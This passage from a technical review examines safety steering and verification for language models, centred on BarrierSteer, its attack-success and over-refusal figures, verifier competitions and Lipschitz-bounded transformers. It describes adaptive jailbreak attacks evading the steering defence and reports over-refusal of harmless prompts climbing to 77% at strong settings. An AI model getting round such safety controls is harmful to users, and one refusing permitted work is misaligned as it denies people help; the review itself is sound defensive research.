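Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer also edits activations, but only at the 20th layer, and its safe set can have a curved boundary. The developer trains four small neural networks, each of which maps an activation h to a number b_k(h). Training penalises the networks if any of the four numbers is negative for a safe activation, or if none is clearly negative for an unsafe one.

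The labels come from replies to 320 harmful requests, each presented with nine kinds of attack. Every token is given its reply's label, which yields about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. For Llama-2-7B, fewer than 4% of these are labelled unsafe. Networks trained on such labels learn something closer to predicting how the reply will end than judging the words so far. Karnik and Bansal train one version of their network this way on purpose.

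To decide on a correction, BarrierSteer assumes that the activation moves exactly as commanded, so that its velocity equals the input u. The model's own movement since the previous token is u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}. If any barrier is negative at h_t, the controller looks for the input closest to u₀ that satisfies a barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)ᵀu + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k.

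Here ∇b_k is the gradient of the barrier and α is the steering strength. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The controller then replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u.

For example, suppose the barrier has one variable, b(h) = h, and α is 0.1. If the model moves the activation from 0.3 to −0.2, then u₀ = −0.5. The constraint requires u to be at least 0.02, so the controller cancels the whole movement and adds 0.02, making the new activation 0.32. If the previous activation was instead −0.3, moving to −0.2 already satisfies the constraint, so the controller leaves the activation at −0.2, outside the safe set.

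Solving a quadratic programme for every token is slow. Tran and colleagues therefore merge the barriers into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k(h)).

With a single barrier, the best input has an explicit formula:

u* = u₀ + max(0, −αB − ∇Bᵀu₀) ∇B / ‖∇B‖².

This is LiSeCo's correction again, except that the direction is now the gradient of a curved barrier and changes from token to token.

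### What Theorem 1 covers

Theorem 1 states that u* satisfies the barrier condition for B. Under the assumed dynamics, an activation inside the merged safe set stays there. If the activation is outside the set, its violation is multiplied by at most e^−α at each step. At α = 0.1, the violation falls by at least about 10% per step, so halving it can take up to seven steps. The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the activation's actual movement over one step is close to its movement under the assumed dynamics.

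The second assumption is doubtful. In a transformer, the next token's activation at layer 20 comes from a new pass through the first 20 layers, which read the earlier tokens' activations only as they were before the correction. The correction can therefore affect the next activation at that layer only by changing which token the model writes. Tran and colleagues reply that they use the approximation for one step at a time and check the barrier again at every token. That is a reasonable way to design a controller, but it means the theorem can't be applied repeatedly, token after token, to cover a whole reply.

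Merging can also shrink the safe set until the theorem covers almost nothing. B can lie below the smallest barrier by as much as (ln K)/κ, where K is the number of barriers. With four barriers and κ = 100, this is a negligible 0.014. But Tran and colleagues also merged 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, with κ = 0.01. In that case, B is non-negative only if the 14 scores average at least 264. Training doesn't push the scores of safe activations that high, because the penalty disappears at zero, so the merged safe set may well be empty.

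That setting nonetheless reduced harmful replies by Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%. With κ = 50, where the merged set almost matches the intended one, the rate was 7.6%. A small κ makes the controller push strongly along roughly the average of all 14 gradients. This evidently prevents harmful replies, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Results under attack

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests held out from training, using the same nine kinds of attack. They also ran an adaptive attack, not used in training, that searches for prompts that work while the defence is active.

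| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The near-zero success rates for standard attacks are therefore evidence about new requests that use familiar attacks. Both the controller and the classifier contribute to these low rates. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed steering method, standard attacks still succeeded at least 12.5% of the time.

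Gemma's 53% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 points. It's the best result among seven steering strengths, and the other six gave between 64% and 73%, close to the undefended 70%. Directional ablation removes one fixed direction from every activation and has no safety guarantee. It reduced the rate to 32%, but Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74% to 50%.

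An adaptive attack can succeed in two ways. The barrier may score a harmful reply as safe, which violates the first premise, that the property in the proof is the right one. Or the barrier may detect the danger but the correction may fail to return the activation to the safe region, which suggests the assumed dynamics are wrong. Varying the steering strength α helps distinguish the two, because α matters only at tokens where some barrier is negative. On Gemma, raising α from 0.1 to 1 didn't reduce the adaptive attack's success, so the attack probably worked by finding prompts whose harmful replies the barrier scored as safe, not because the corrections were too weak. Recording the barrier's value before and after each correction during successful attacks would test this.

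Stronger steering helped on Qwen2-1.5B, but it had a major downside. Over-refusal in the table is the share of prompts the model refused from a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

| Steering strength α | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
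| 0.3 | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

The step from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halves the attack's success rate with almost no loss on these measures. At the strongest setting, the model refuses about three quarters of the harmless prompts, and its MMLU score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the remaining protection may come from the model becoming bad at answering anything. Ministral-8B deteriorates sooner. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 19.6% to 11.3%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score from 63% to 10%.

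Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer doesn't give a worst-case safety guarantee, because finite data can't certify every possible reply and the layers after the correction can still turn a safe-looking activation into unsafe text. They also say that one correction may leave the activation outside the safe set, and that the method isn't yet ready for production.

### The cost of each token

| Controller | What its theorem covers | Work for each token |
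|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | the probe's score at each steered layer | one dot product per layer, plus a vector addition if needed |
| PID steering | the average error over training prompts | one vector addition per layer |
| Text-level barrier filter | the classifier's score for the text | up to one classifier run per candidate token |
| Latent reachability | no guarantee for the learned value function | one small network, plus a search when its value is low |
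| BarrierSteer | one correction, under assumed dynamics | four small networks, plus a gradient when steering |

Tran and colleagues timed BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B, using one H200 GPU and processing one request at a time. For each token that needed steering, the explicit formula added 2.40 milliseconds and the quadratic programme added 33.77. SaP, an earlier method that runs 100 steps of gradient descent to move the activation into a region with flat sides, added 190.67. If all 500 tokens of a reply needed steering, the total delays would be 1.2, 17 and 95 seconds respectively. In practice, many tokens need no steering. On a set of harmful requests, total generation time rose from 35.3 seconds to 39.4 with the explicit formula (a 12% increase) and to 102 with SaP.

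Nearly all of the 2.40 milliseconds is spent evaluating the barriers and their gradient. The four networks have 23.6 million parameters, which an H200 can read from memory in about 20 microseconds even at 32 bits each. Most of the delay is therefore probably the overhead of starting many small operations, which better engineering could reduce. The networks' share of the computation should also fall as models grow. With activations of 8,192 numbers, four such networks would have about 78 million parameters, or 0.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model.

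Memory can be a bigger problem. A-LQR computes a gain matrix for each layer. For 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, storing these matrices at 16 bits per number takes

80 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 10.7 GB.

Multiplying by all the full matrices K_k adds about 5.4 billion multiplications per token, roughly 8% of what a 70-billion-parameter model already needs. To track one fixed feature, however, the controller uses only the product K_kv_k, a single vector that the developer can compute in advance. Together, these vectors take 1.3 MB, and the feature directions take another 1.3 MB. But the tracking-error theorem is about the controller that needs the full matrices.

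### Many users and many chips

A commercial server usually generates tokens for a batch of users at once so that it reads the model's weights only once per step. LiSeCo and PID steering work well with batching because they apply the same vectors to every request. A controller that steers only when necessary loses much of its advantage. If each request independently needs steering at 5% of its tokens, at least one request in a batch of 64 needs it at 96% of the steps. Unless the server can set that request aside, all 64 users wait. The wait is a few milliseconds with the explicit formula, but with SaP almost every token could take an extra fifth of a second.

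The largest models don't fit on one chip. If the chips divide each layer between them, every chip usually receives the full activation after each layer, so each can calculate the same correction without further communication. If the chips hold only parts of the activation, they need to exchange a partial sum for each dot product. Full gain matrices are harder to use because the chips have to divide them up like the model's own weights. When different chips hold different layers, a controller that measures a late layer and steers an early one can act only on the next token. This is the same one-step delay that the tank could tolerate, but nobody has shown that a language model can.

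Monitoring is easier than control because a monitor can work alongside generation and stop a reply a few tokens late, while a controller has to finish before the next layer can start. Kramár and colleagues report that the Gemini probes use little compute, but those probes only read activations. For a controller, the delay at each token matters as well as the average compute.

### Repeating the work after an update

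A developer has to recompute or at least recheck the probes, barriers and gains after each update to the model. This takes little computing for small models. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained each layer's probe in two minutes on one GPU. For Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues needed 45 to 60 minutes to collect activations and another 5 to 10 to train the barriers. Testing against standard and adaptive attacks took over an hour, and testing general abilities took one to three hours. Altogether, one round takes roughly three to six hours on two H200 GPUs.

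A developer could easily do this for each release of a model of that size. But the updated model writes different replies, which need new labels, and the earlier attack results no longer apply. The developer would also have to re-establish any bound on the barrier's error or the layers' curvature. If the proof takes months, the developer may have replaced the model before the proof is finished.

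## Proving that a certificate holds

The time a proof takes depends mostly on how many states it has to cover. Training a certificate on sampled states checks the condition only at those states, but the theorem requires it to hold throughout a region. Random tests are a poor substitute for a proof because they can miss a region where the condition fails. With six state variables, a failing region one tenth as wide as the state space in each direction fills a millionth of the volume, and a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. With 4,096 variables, a failing region could be 99% as wide as the state space in every direction and still fill only about 10^−18 of the volume. An attacker might still find it, because attackers don't search at random.

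### Grids and learned value functions

Standard Hamilton–Jacobi reachability stores a value at every point on a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, a system with six variables needs 10^12 points, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. An activation of 8,192 numbers would need 10^16384 points.

Learned solvers replace this table with a neural network trained at sampled states to satisfy the equation that the true values satisfy. The network's size depends on how complicated the value function is rather than directly on the number of variables, so the method can handle systems far too large for a grid. But it lacks the grid's guarantee that, for well-behaved problems, the error shrinks to zero as the points get closer together. A trained network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong at some states, so someone has to check it afterwards.

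Many learned certificates fail that check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 12 test cases, called cersyve, containing learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network, has to decide whether each certificate keeps the system safe starting from every state in a bounded state space. The best verifiers proved six and refuted the other six. Some failures were to be expected, because the set includes certificates from both before and after fine-tuning.

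### Why exact search is hard

Most networks that verifiers handle use the ReLU function, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once the verifier fixes an on-off pattern for the neurons, the network is linear, and standard algorithms can quickly decide whether any input that produces that pattern violates the property. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

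No known method avoids this growth in every case. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying a neural network is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If A, B and C are 1 for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 when that clause is false and 0 otherwise. Summing the outputs of one such neuron per clause gives a network whose output is 0 exactly when all the clauses are true. A few extra neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 0 would solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

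However, NP-completeness only describes how difficult the hardest cases are. The competition included 100 puzzles encoded this way, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all. Three verifiers also solved all 186 cases involving ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

### Bounding a network by hand

Verifiers succeed on such cases by computing bounds that rule out many patterns at once. The tank's barrier function is small enough to show how this works, because it is a network with two neurons:

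h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

With the feedback controller the next state is 0.5x. For γ = 0.5, the barrier condition is

c(x) = h(0.5x) − 0.5h(x) ≥ 0.

Algebra shows that c(x) is exactly 0.5 for every x. A verifier usually can't simplify a trained network in this way, so it has to work forwards from the inputs.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number with its lowest and highest possible values. For x between −1 and 1:

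- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so h(x) lies in [−1, 1].
- ReLU(0.5x) and ReLU(−0.5x) each lie in [0, 0.5], so h(0.5x) lies in [0, 1].
- c(x) therefore lies in [−0.5, 1.5].

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the condition holds with a margin. The intervals bound ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately, which leaves out the fact that they are never both positive.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, so h(x) lies in [0, 1], h(0.5x) in [0.5, 1] and c(x) in [0, 1]. The other half is symmetrical, so one split completes the proof. In general, the verifier keeps splitting the parts whose bounds are inconclusive until it has proved all of them, found a real violation or run out of time.

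Better bounds reduce the need to split. The verifier can bound each neuron's output with two straight lines, one above and one below, instead of two numbers. Between −1 and 1, the line 0.5x + 0.5 lies above ReLU(x), and 0.5 − 0.5x lies above ReLU(−x). These lines add up to 1, so h(x) ≥ 0 without any splitting. The same step gives h(0.5x) ≥ 0.5. An upper bound on h(x) needs lines below the two neurons' outputs. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(x). Choosing slope 0 for both neurons gives h(x) ≤ 1, so c(x) ≥ 0, which completes the proof. Choosing the line x below ReLU(x) and 0 below ReLU(−x) gives only c(x) ≥ 0.5x, which is −0.5 at x = −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in the competition, uses gradient ascent to search for good bounds of this kind.

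Loose bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose one layer turns the numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which returns a and b. If a and b lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds each output by [−2, 2] after the first layer and still by [−2, 2] after the second. Every further pair of layers doubles the width, so after 20 layers the bounds are 1,024 times too wide. A verifier could merge the layers in this example, but the ReLUs between layers in real networks prevent that. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such overestimates can make bounding methods fail badly, though it also says that these methods work well in practice.

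Splitting can't fully make up for depth when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 boxes, but halving each of 4,096 gives about 10^1233. For large networks, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a neuron is on or off and rely on the bounds to make most of those splits unnecessary.

### Attention and layer normalisation

Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because the attention score between two tokens is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. Interval bounds ignore any relationship between the factors. If x and y each lie in [−1, 1], intervals put their product in [−1, 1] too, even when y always equals x and the product, x², is never negative. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces adjustable linear bounds for these products. These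 bounds made it possible to verify many cases that existing methods could not, and the improvement in the bounds was larger for deeper networks.

Softmax then turns the scores into weights by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. For two scores a and b in [−1, 1], bounding the numerator and denominator separately allows weights from 0.07 to 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight for a as 1/(1 + e^(b − a)) before bounding it gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88. With thousands of tokens, every weight depends on thousands of scores, which makes tight bounds harder to find.

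Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation anywhere from 0.01 to 2, an entry 1 above the average could become anything from 0.5 to 100. But no entry of a normalised vector of 4,096 numbers can exceed 64. Adding this limit to the verifier by hand tightens the bounds, but they still don't capture how the entries vary together.

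### Verifiers in 2026

The 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compared 13 verifiers on 30 sets of test cases, up from seven verifiers and 25 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second.

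The table gives the number of cases that the top three verifiers either proved or refuted in some of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Learned safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
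| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The Lyapunov task has by far the smallest network, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that hold. PyRAT's eight successes were all counterexamples. The task is hard because the verifier has to cover whole rings of the state space, and bounds are loose over large regions. Kaulen and colleagues report that a better splitting technique, new to α,β-CROWN in 2025, cut the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half. The proofs also depend on how accurately a small neural network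 models the drone's true dynamics.

VGG-16 has half a million times as many parameters, but the properties to be verified cover only small changes to a single image. Some allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's activity almost fixed. α,β-CROWN needed 9 to 26 seconds for 15 of the 18 cases and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the inputs takes little compute.

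The vision transformers use attention to combine many inputs, but they have only two or three layers. No pixel may change by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The models also use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation is a fixed linear function after training, so the results don't show how well verifiers work on networks with layer normalisation.

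The four barrier networks in BarrierSteer together have fewer parameters than VGG-16. But a proof of forward invariance would have to cover a large region in thousands of dimensions rather than a tiny box around one activation. It would also have to include the language model layers that produce the next activation, and Llama-7B alone has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

### One verifier's results on the vision transformers

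The official winner on the vision transformers was ACT, which finished tenth overall. It reported that all 200 properties hold, taking only about a second for each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 within the limit of 100 seconds per case.

Two results give good reason to doubt that ACT proved all 200. ACT took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds per case, whereas α,β-CROWN proved some cases in under two seconds and needed almost a minute for others. ACT was also much weaker on ordinary image networks, proving 35 properties in the set based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

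The test cases' designers warn that the set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, meaning ones that report proofs of false statements. They had removed the cases in which a strong attack found a counterexample, and a verifier loses points for a false "holds" only if another verifier finds a counterexample. A program that answered "holds" every time would probably have received full marks.

This doesn't show that any of ACT's answers is wrong. Most of the properties may well be true, since a strong attack failed to refute them, and ACT may have found better bounds for these networks. The organisers penalised ten of its answers in other sets, but they penalise missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. ACT didn't take part in SoundnessBench, a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Until its developers publish proofs that others can check, 123 is the safer figure.

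Other verifiers make mistakes too. On the 60 cases of SoundnessBench, the organisers penalised eight answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small, separate program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the verifier's code. This would be especially useful for verifiers like Vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote, although the organisers penalised none of its answers.

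### Closed loops

Most of these tests involve one pass through a network. In a closed loop, the verifier's overestimate at one step is part of the starting set for the next, so the overestimate can grow with each step.

Sasaki and colleagues compared four verifiers on 12 such systems, including a car, a drone and a spacecraft. None of the neural controllers had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The systems were the same as in 2025, and the verifiers could settle essentially the same cases, although one of them, JuliaReach, became considerably faster.

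Whether a proof succeeds, and how long it takes, can depend heavily on the verifier. In one example, the task was to prove that the altitude of a drone with 12 state variables settles within a narrow band during five seconds of flight, or 50 control steps. The verifier CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting region into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach couldn't prove it for the full starting region, but succeeded for one a hundredth as wide in each direction.

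The spacecraft task, in which the craft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the docking target, remained unsolved. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set CORA computes grows until it is useless. JuliaReach proved the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, since the dynamics and the controller are fairly simple. Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

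Small changes to the setup can also reverse a verification result. Three verifiers proved that a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its safe range. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously, and in that case a simulation misses the safe range. Both results are correct, but immrax's doesn't apply to the controller that the other three tested.

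### Sets of prompts

For text, the region a certificate must cover is a set of strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

One way to cover many strings at once is to enclose their vectors in a box and bound the network's output over the whole box. The sentence classifiers in the competition are verified this way. Their designers took sentences, such as questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into a vector. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box containing these vectors. The verifier then had to decide whether a small classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

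α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases. They proved 418 and refuted 662. A refutation may not matter in practice, because the point where the classifier fails may not be the vector of any sentence. The proofs are also narrower than they sound. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and the language model that produces the vectors isn't part of the proof at all.

### The tree of possible replies

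*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) examines the possible replies to a single fixed prompt using model checking, which explores all the states of a system to decide whether a stated property holds. At every step, a full tree of replies would branch once for every token in the vocabulary. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps only the most likely tokens, until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a dead end. A model checker then computes the exact probability of an event within the truncated tree.

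For example, one analysis gave the model Mistral-7B the prompt "The player won because" and examined the next five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The tree had about 255,000 states and took over six hours to build and another seven to check. The computed probability that a reply leans towards male words was 3.65%.

For an event like this, the result is a lower bound on the true probability, because the model can take every path in the tree, but it isn't an upper bound. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, only 0.8^5, or 33%, is left after five tokens. The true figure could then be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%, and the upper limit rises if 15 tokens don't reach the threshold. Adding the dead-end probability to each result would give an upper bound.

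For safety, the upper bound is the one that matters. With the same settings, the computed probability that Llama-2-7B's reply leans towards female words was 0.0000. This doesn't prove that such replies are impossible or even rare, because they could be among the discarded paths. Gross and colleagues accurately present their results as properties of the truncated process. For runs of ten tokens, they lowered α to 0.6 and k to 3, so the tree may contain as little as 0.6% of the total probability.

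The tool cannot feasibly check longer replies. To keep 99% of the probability over 500 tokens, it could discard only about 0.002% at each step. Even if keeping two tokens at each step were enough, the tree would have about 10^150 branches. Sampling whole replies takes far less computation, but it gives an estimate with a margin of error rather than a proof.

The results also apply to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock". With greedy decoding the tree has a single branch, so one run shows what the model writes after a given prompt, and the only difficulty left is the number of possible prompts.

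### Rounding

Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders, so the same model and prompt can produce slightly different results.

Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The deployed network may violate a property that its idealised version satisfies, and the verifier's own bounds may be slightly wrong. The linear bounds for the tank gave a lower bound of exactly 0 on c(x), so a rounding error that lowered it even slightly would make the proof fail. An error that raised the bound would be more dangerous if the true minimum were just below 0, because the verifier could then prove something false. Verifiers can keep their bounds valid by always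 rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic, but as of 2026 they claim this only for CPUs, not for the GPUs that make large problems feasible.

Ladner and colleagues had to account for rounding when they judged counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted an input that came within a small tolerance of violating a property, so a verifier could receive credit for refuting a property that was true as stated. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance, as computed with one fixed version of the software. For violations within 0.0001 of the limit, the result can still depend on the software and the chip.

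In a language model, a tiny difference in the scores can change which token scores highest, and then the rest of the reply. A proof about a deployed model would have to treat rounding error as another disturbance at every layer, and worst-case bounds on that error widen with depth, as the intervals do.

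## Training or converting models so that they are easier to bound

Bounds on a deep network become loose because each layer may magnify any change in its input. A developer can make a model easier to bound by training it so that its layers magnify changes less, choosing an architecture with simpler dynamics, or converting the model into a form that existing tools can check.

### How sensitivity multiplies

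A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). If one layer has a constant of 2 and the next has 3, the two together magnify a change in the input at most sixfold. For 80 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 10^14.

A network's true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer takes two numbers, doubles the first and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product for 40 such pairs of layers is 2^80, or about 10^24. But the network returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1.

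Transformers add further difficulties. Each block adds its output to its input, so even a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double a change. Attention has no finite constant, because its scores multiply one token's vector by another's, and the rate at which such products change grows without limit as the vectors get longer. Softmax isn't the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its constant is one half, and measurements on GPT-2 reached 0.4999. Layer normalisation can also magnify a tiny difference enormously when a vector's entries are nearly equal.

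### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced or removed each of these components. They dropped layer normalisation and shrank the attention scores, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. In a model with N layers, they also replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average:

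((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x).

If every block has a constant of 1, so does the whole stack. With a constant of K per block, each layer contributes a factor of 1 + (K − 1)/N, and N layers together contribute at most e^(K−1), however large N is. For K = 2, that limit is about 2.7. But if the weights can stretch vectors, attention's constant depends on the size of the activations, and the bound on that size also grows from layer to layer, so the total rises steeply with depth.

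The weights therefore need limits too. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues bring each matrix's norm back within a chosen limit. One method, spectral normalisation, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the largest stretch factors. It replaces each factor x with y = x − αx³, then replaces y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.3 stays at 0.2999.

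The Lipschitz bound also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. An update from the optimiser Muon has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. Weight decay shrinks the weight matrix by a fraction λη at each step, so growth and shrinkage balance at a norm of 1/λ, and a matrix that starts below this limit stays below it. AdamW, an older and widely used optimiser, has no such limit on its updates. In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and transformers with two million parameters, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers reached 45% accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and a soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay.

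Muon doesn't keep weights small by itself. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight norms drift upwards without weight decay, and avoids the drift by controlling the norm of each matrix row. In one language model trained at a high learning rate, *Musec* (2026) measured norms of 300 to 400 with plain Muon and below 10 with a method that clips the norms.

Newhouse and colleagues then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

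| Model | Norm limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss equivalent to choosing evenly among about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary transformer. The model in the last row matches the ordinary transformer but needed four times as much training text. On Shakespeare's works, a much smaller, three-layer model reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the conflict is mild for shallow models on easy text.

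### What a bound of 10^264 proves

Suppose the most likely next token scores 5 points more than the runner-up, and no score changes by more than L times the change in the input vectors. The prediction then can't change until some input vector has moved by at least 5/(2L). For L = 10, that distance is 0.25. For L = 10^264, it is 2.5 × 10^−264. The guarantee is still true, but it covers no change that the computer could make, because the smallest positive number a 32-bit format can store is around 10^−45.

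Even the bound of 10 is weak for text. The vectors of two unrelated tokens, each of size 1, are typically about 1.4 apart, so the leading token would need a 28-point advantage to guarantee that replacing one word leaves the prediction unchanged. The assumption about the scores was also generous, because Newhouse and colleagues bound the root-mean-square change over the whole vocabulary, and a single score may change by more. Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures distance in edits to the text, which suits language better.

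The model with the bound of 10^264 may still be fairly insensitive to changes in its input. Newhouse and colleagues point to its small activations as a sign that it operates far from the worst case, but activation size doesn't measure sensitivity. Changing some inputs slightly and measuring the effect would give a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant, which could then be anywhere between that limit and 10^264.

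Local bounds, which hold only near a given input, are tighter than global ones. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound for the attention mechanism based on how each token's attention is distributed. This bound was tighter than earlier ones on a large vision transformer. But a controller would need a new bound for every context that arises in a conversation.

A small constant would still prove only that the output is stable. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong classifier stays wrong throughout the certified region. Similarly, a language model that complies with a harmful request would also comply with slightly altered versions of it.

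The program that calculates the certificate can also be wrong. Many programs, including the one Newhouse and colleagues use, estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the norm and makes the certified region too large. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier with exploitable flaws that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits. Small changes within the certified distance altered the model's predictions on more than 1.58% of the digits, so some of the certificates were wrong.

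### Larger models with useful bounds

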